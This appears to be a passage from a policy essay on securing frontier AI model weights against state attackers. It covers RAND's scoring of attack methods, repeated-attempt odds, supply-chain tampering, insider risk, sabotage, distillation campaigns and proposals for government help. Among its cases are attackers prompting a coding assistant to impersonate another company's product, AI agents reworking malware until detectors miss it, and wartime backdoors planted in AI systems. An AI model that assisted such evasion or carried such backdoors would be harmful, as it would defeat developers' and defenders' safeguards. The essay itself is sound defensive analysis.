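| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
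| Tricking employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting flaws the target hasn't patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a large supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising equipment or services the target uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
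| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Digital access to an air-gapped network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Breaking physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Distilling the model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The most capable state operations (OC5) get the top score on 20 of the 38 attack methods, ordinary state operations on nine, and criminal groups and insiders on two. An OC5 attacker therefore has many good options, and a developer that blocks one is still exposed to the others.

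The lower scores near the bottom are more encouraging. For methods that overcome a particular defence, RAND assumes that the target has that defence. An air gap would therefore stop most ordinary state operations that tried to cross it, but fewer than half of the top-priority ones. An intruder who got across might have only a narrow connection, and would still have to move terabytes through it.

These scores are expert judgements, not figures derived from counts of real attacks. RAND asked its specialists for estimates, showed them the draft scores and held workshops where they could argue about them. Most of them commented on fewer than half of the methods. RAND calls the results a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. The specialists agreed much less about states than about amateurs and criminals, and less about spies, suppliers or buildings than about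 software, so the scores that matter most for defence against a state are the least certain.

The scores also describe an average technology company with only SL1 protection, which is weaker than a frontier developer's. An attack counts as successful even if it only brings the thief closer to the weights. For both reasons, a 5 in the table doesn't mean a state has an 80% chance of stealing a frontier model.

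RAND gives reasons the threat could also be worse than the scores suggest. It expects states to have methods that outside specialists don't know about. It also assumes a foreign attacker working in secret, and a company would find it much harder to defend itself against a break-in by its own government.

### Ten attempts at 5%

States can try more than once. If ten independent attempts each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With fifty attempts, it is about 92%. If the developer cuts the chance per attempt from 5% to 1%, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds falls to about 10%.

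Real attempts on the same developer aren't independent, because they all face the same defences. Suppose the figure is 5% because one developer in twenty has a hole that any competent intruder would find, and the other nineteen have none. Ten attempts on a randomly chosen developer then have a 5% chance of getting in, the same as one attempt.

Both sides also learn from failed attempts. If the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance of success by one percentage point, from 5% on the first to 14% on the tenth, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 63%. If the developer notices the first failure and fixes enough to cut the other nine attempts to 2% each, that chance falls to 21%.

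The same 5% can thus lead to almost any result, depending largely on what the developer does after a failed attack. Palo Alto Networks blocked one attempt during the SolarWinds campaign and took it for an isolated incident. A developer that finds an intruder at the outer defences should assume that others are trying elsewhere and search for them.

### Is any security "state-proof"?

No security is certain to keep a state out. RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security includes several US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, all of which had a motive to protect themselves.

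A developer can answer this objection by defining success as a probability over a period. It might aim, for example, for an 80% to 90% chance that even one of a rival state's highest-priority operations fails to steal the weights within two years. At 80%, the developer accepts a risk of theft of slightly under 1% a month.

Sceptics doubt that any measures could achieve even this for a file that people use every day. They point out that RAND's lists leave out some standard espionage techniques, and that a company can enforce a bad policy perfectly. They also expect companies to refuse the measures that would work, above all complete isolation, then adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. This last worry seems the best founded. Anthropic has already doubted that it could isolate its networks in time, and the draft SL5 design keeps its protection only by excluding service to the public.

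Nobody can measure the probability directly either. Two years without a known theft could mean that security was good or that nobody noticed a theft. Mock attacks can show that an estimate is too optimistic, but they can't confirm it. The definition is still more useful than "secure against states", because a developer using it must specify which attacker it has in mind and how long the protection has to last.

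No single developer can stop a state from stealing a similar model from another developer. Suppose five developers have models of similar quality, and each has an independent 80% chance of keeping its own secure for two years. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so a state that would be satisfied with any one of the models will probably get one.

### When a delay is worth having

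Delaying a theft gives the developer more time to detect it and makes the stolen model less valuable, because rivals catch up in the meantime. Suppose a model is *L* months ahead of what the thief's country could otherwise use. If the thief gets it *t* months after the developer finishes it, the country gains *L* − *t* months, or nothing once *t* reaches *L*.

If a model is eight months ahead of a rival state's, the state gains seven months by stealing it after one month and four months by stealing it after four. After nine months it gains nothing, because by then it has built or downloaded a model that is as good. Protection is therefore most valuable when it delays theft for longer than the lead, and further delay adds little. A shorter delay may be enough in practice. If the operation costs the state as much as two months of lead is worth, a six-month delay leaves it with no net gain.

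Rinberg and colleagues aim to stretch a covert theft "from minutes and hours to days and years" by checking model answers. A delay of days gives the security team time to act but by itself protects little of the value of an eight-month lead. A delay of a year would protect most of that value even if nobody noticed the theft.

A thief who keeps a foothold can start again with each new model, so the developer has to delay the theft every time. Some dangers also persist after better models appear. If a model can help someone build a weapon, delaying its theft by a year only delays that danger by a year.

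Gekker and colleagues warn that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. That estimate seems high for one model that is only months ahead, but it is plausible if the stolen model speeds up the thief's research. As AI does more of that research, an eight-month lead will represent more progress, and each month of delay will be worth more.

### What a stronger network does not stop

A state that can't steal the weights over the network can try to get them through the developer's suppliers, staff or buildings. It can also copy the model's behavior without obtaining the weights.

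#### Tampered hardware

A state can alter a chip's design, its firmware, or a finished server on its way to the customer. Inside an air-gapped network, a tampered part has no easy way to send out terabytes of data. It could still weaken encryption or corrupt a training run, and a tampered egress limiter might let out more data than it should.

Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers rank their components by how much depends on each, buy from approved manufacturers, and inspect deliveries for counterfeits and tampering. Suppliers would have to impose the same rules on their subcontractors. Inspection is more likely to find an extra part on a circuit board than a change inside a chip with billions of transistors.

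The draft also recommends using several suppliers where feasible. For ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go further and recommend separate vendors for separate compartments, so that one compromised supplier doesn't expose everything. This works for network cards and encryption devices but is much harder for accelerators, because few companies make competitive ones and each needs its own software.

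Outsiders could check some of this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that auditors inspect AI chips, including any built-in secure enclaves or location tracking, for tampering. Such inspections need a trustworthy record of each chip's condition when it left the factory, which is one reason they take so long to set up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years.

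#### Recruited and coerced staff

An enclave reduces the number of people a state could usefully recruit, but somebody still has to maintain it. RAND's specialists disagreed about how many people should be able to reach the weights. Some said the weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that narrower software interfaces ease the conflict, because they let people use a model without being able to copy it.

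The strictest rules for research secrets go well beyond a company's usual powers. At ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would bar anyone in a top compartment from belonging to another, impose a waiting period on transfers, and possibly house staff on site. A state that recruited one researcher would get the secrets of one compartment and would have to start a new operation for the next. These rules would make espionage harder but not prevent it. They would also drive away some of the best researchers, who have other offers, and might give a few who stay a grievance that a recruiter could use.

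#### Physical sabotage

A state that can't copy a rival's model may settle for stopping it. An attacker can cut a data centre's power or damage its cooling without touching the network, and perhaps without entering the site. RAND's scores cover only theft, so they are little help in judging the risk of sabotage. The score for an armed break-in, 60% to 80% for OC5, includes the attacker's willingness to try, which probably depends on whether the state expects retaliation. Sabotage that looks like an accident, such as a fire blamed on an electrical fault, is therefore a greater worry than an open attack.

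Protection against sabotage conflicts with protection against theft. To survive the loss of a building, the developer needs a copy of its latest checkpoint at another site, but each copy gives a thief another target. An encrypted copy kept offline at a second guarded site, with the key stored elsewhere, is a reasonable compromise. It preserves the work done so far, but the developer would still have to replace thousands of destroyed accelerators.

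A state may also plant a flaw years before it wants to use it. Nevo gives the example of a foreign adversary that inserts backdoors into an AI system for use in wartime. The backdoors don't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so it has little commercial reason to look for them.

#### Independent rediscovery

Secrecy can lengthen a developer's lead but can't make it permanent, because no security measure stops other people from having the same idea. Researchers elsewhere read the same literature and work on the same problems, and they can learn from a new product that something is possible even if they can't learn how it was done.

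#### Copying through normal access

The largest known copying effort used model outputs rather than stolen weights. The NSA, CISA and FBI report in their joint advisory from September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that six Chinese companies trained their models on the outputs of American ones. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say they have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

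The companies bought access through the developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers whose systems hide who is asking. They also used a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to get around geographic restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of programmers. When a developer blocked one route, automated systems switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers in case the developer was deliberately spoiling them.

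Moonshot AI took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3, according to the advisory, and Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into acting as if it were a MiniMax product.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, a stronger claim than saying it helped. Some details are also imprecise. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025. The overall account is still credible because the named routes are cheap and don't require a break-in.

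If it is right, RAND's 2024 score for distillation looks too low. RAND gave even a top-priority state operation only a 40% to 60% chance of success, and these were companies with paid accounts. RAND did say the score could change very rapidly. However, a distilled model acquires some of the original's abilities and may lack others, and nobody can distil a model that its developer keeps to itself.

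The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum rate. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing evidence among developers, cloud platforms and resellers. Sharing evidence looks the most useful, since the distilling companies deliberately spread their requests so that no one provider sees the whole campaign. Changing the answers is riskier, because a customer wrongly suspected of distilling will get worse answers without knowing why.

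If rivals can use distillation to learn much of what a public model does within months, the model's lead is short and its weights are less worth stealing. An unreleased model keeps its lead for longer, so it deserves the strictest protection.

### Does AI help the attacker or the defender?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains some of the best evidence that AI helps state attackers. It describes an espionage group that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian hackers who broke into Microsoft by guessing a password. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware. If so, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it.

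Detection used to slow attackers down, because once a security company published a way to recognise a tool, the attacker's programmers had to write a new one. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted this burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory". In a criminal attack described in the same report, intruders went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A security team that reviews its alerts every morning would have missed the intrusion until it was over.

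Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what a typical attack looks like. Apart from one distillation case, none involved its Fable or Mythos models. Attackers with access to stronger models could presumably do more.

There is also substantial evidence that AI can help defenders. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told the US Congress in June that models can now find unknown flaws in real software by themselves, and that defenders can use them to find flaws, fix them and run tests. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The testimony named water, energy, healthcare and local government among the sectors where poorly funded operators face the greatest risk. Nevo is less optimistic about timing, because defenders have to evaluate, approve and install a new tool across critical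 systems, while an attacker can use it at once.

Unlike most defenders, frontier developers have the strongest models before anyone else, plenty of computing power, and staff who know how to use both. A developer can spend months using its newest model to look for flaws in an enclave's code before any outsider has a model as good. If the code is small and changes slowly, the number of remaining flaws should shrink. A hardware egress limit also remains useful against an intruder who uses AI to do everything else at machine speed.

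Outside the enclave, the attacker probably has the advantage. Research code changes too fast for its flaws to run out, and the developer's own agents add new ones. Agents can also reveal secrets, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access to a company's code may show people material from compartments they don't belong to. Meserole suggests that, for riskier uses, no single agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outside, because an attacker needs all three to steal data through it. Removing any of the three makes an agent less useful, and researchers will be tempted to restore what was removed.

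AI therefore strengthens the case for protecting the weights with a small amount of well-checked code. It is much less helpful for securing the parts of a company where people talk, experiment and install new software.

### The case for government help

Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year US national effort to make SL5 achievable. He argues that companies won't reach that level on their own because each bears only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state steals or corrupts its model, and loses ground to competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't.

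Some of what Nevo asks for is beyond any company's reach:

- *Intelligence.* Spy agencies would collect information on threats to AI developers and share it, with faster security clearances for key staff.
- *Mock attacks.* Every quarter, the NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems with zero-days, physical intrusion and borrowed employee credentials. Commercial testers can't reproduce those methods.
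- *Vetting.* Government agencies would design a screening process for staff with sensitive access. The rules for private nuclear plants offer a precedent.
- *Supply chains.* The Commerce Department would trace AI hardware and software from manufacture to use, including the shipping routes where someone could tamper with them.
- *A secure data centre.* The government would start with small pilot sites that run finished models, then build and own full-scale SL5 facilities at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Public-private partnerships would operate them.

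*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* similarly predicts that companies will need advice and support from their country's security agencies at the upper levels. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds an international reason to start early. Countries that agree to limit AI may want to check how other countries use their models, which is easier if the weights stay in a few places and can't leak.

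#### Objections

The simplest objection is cost, and it applies mainly to the data centre, which would cost tens of billions of dollars and may be out of date when it opens. The pilot sites are a sensible answer because they would reveal design mistakes cheaply. Nevo would also use them in an emergency to secure a model that is found to be dangerous only after training.

Nevo argues that the programme would create an option and wouldn't in itself slow AI development. That is true of preparing the tools, but earlier experience with compartments and isolated networks suggests that using them would slow research. A company in a close race will want to delay using them. The option also loses value if nobody practises it. A developer that has never moved a training run into an isolated facility is unlikely to do it well for the first time in a crisis.

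Secrecy limits what a government can share with AI labs. An engineer who receives classified intelligence may not be able to tell the colleagues who have to act on it, and many AI researchers are foreign citizens who can't easily get a clearance. Intelligence agencies also have a conflict of interest, because they can no longer use a zero-day once they report it to a developer. Nevo acknowledges that the US government has previously declined to share some of its anti-tampering technology.

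Companies also have to share information with the government and with one another. Meserole asks for clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allow companies to share with one another, and on whether the public could later demand to see what they tell the government. Without that guidance, a company's lawyers may advise it to say nothing, even when a warning would help a competitor stop the same intruder.

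The hardest objection to answer is that a government that owned the building, vetted the staff and knew how to break in would have great power over the models inside. Nevo wants the NSA to help lead the mock attacks, but the NSA tapped Google's private cables. Developers outside the United States, and foreign customers of American ones, have even more reason to worry. A company could keep some independence by holding the decryption keys itself and requiring its own staff to approve any access to the weights, but this would offer limited protection against a government that can change the law.

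These objections apply more to some kinds of help than to others. Warnings about foreign operations cost little compared with a data centre and give the government no control over the models. Mock attacks would give it some control, because the agencies would learn each developer's weaknesses, but a written agreement could limit what they keep and require them to report every flaw they use. Government ownership of the facilities that run the most capable models is a much larger step, and a legislature should decide on it openly before a theft or crisis forces a decision.
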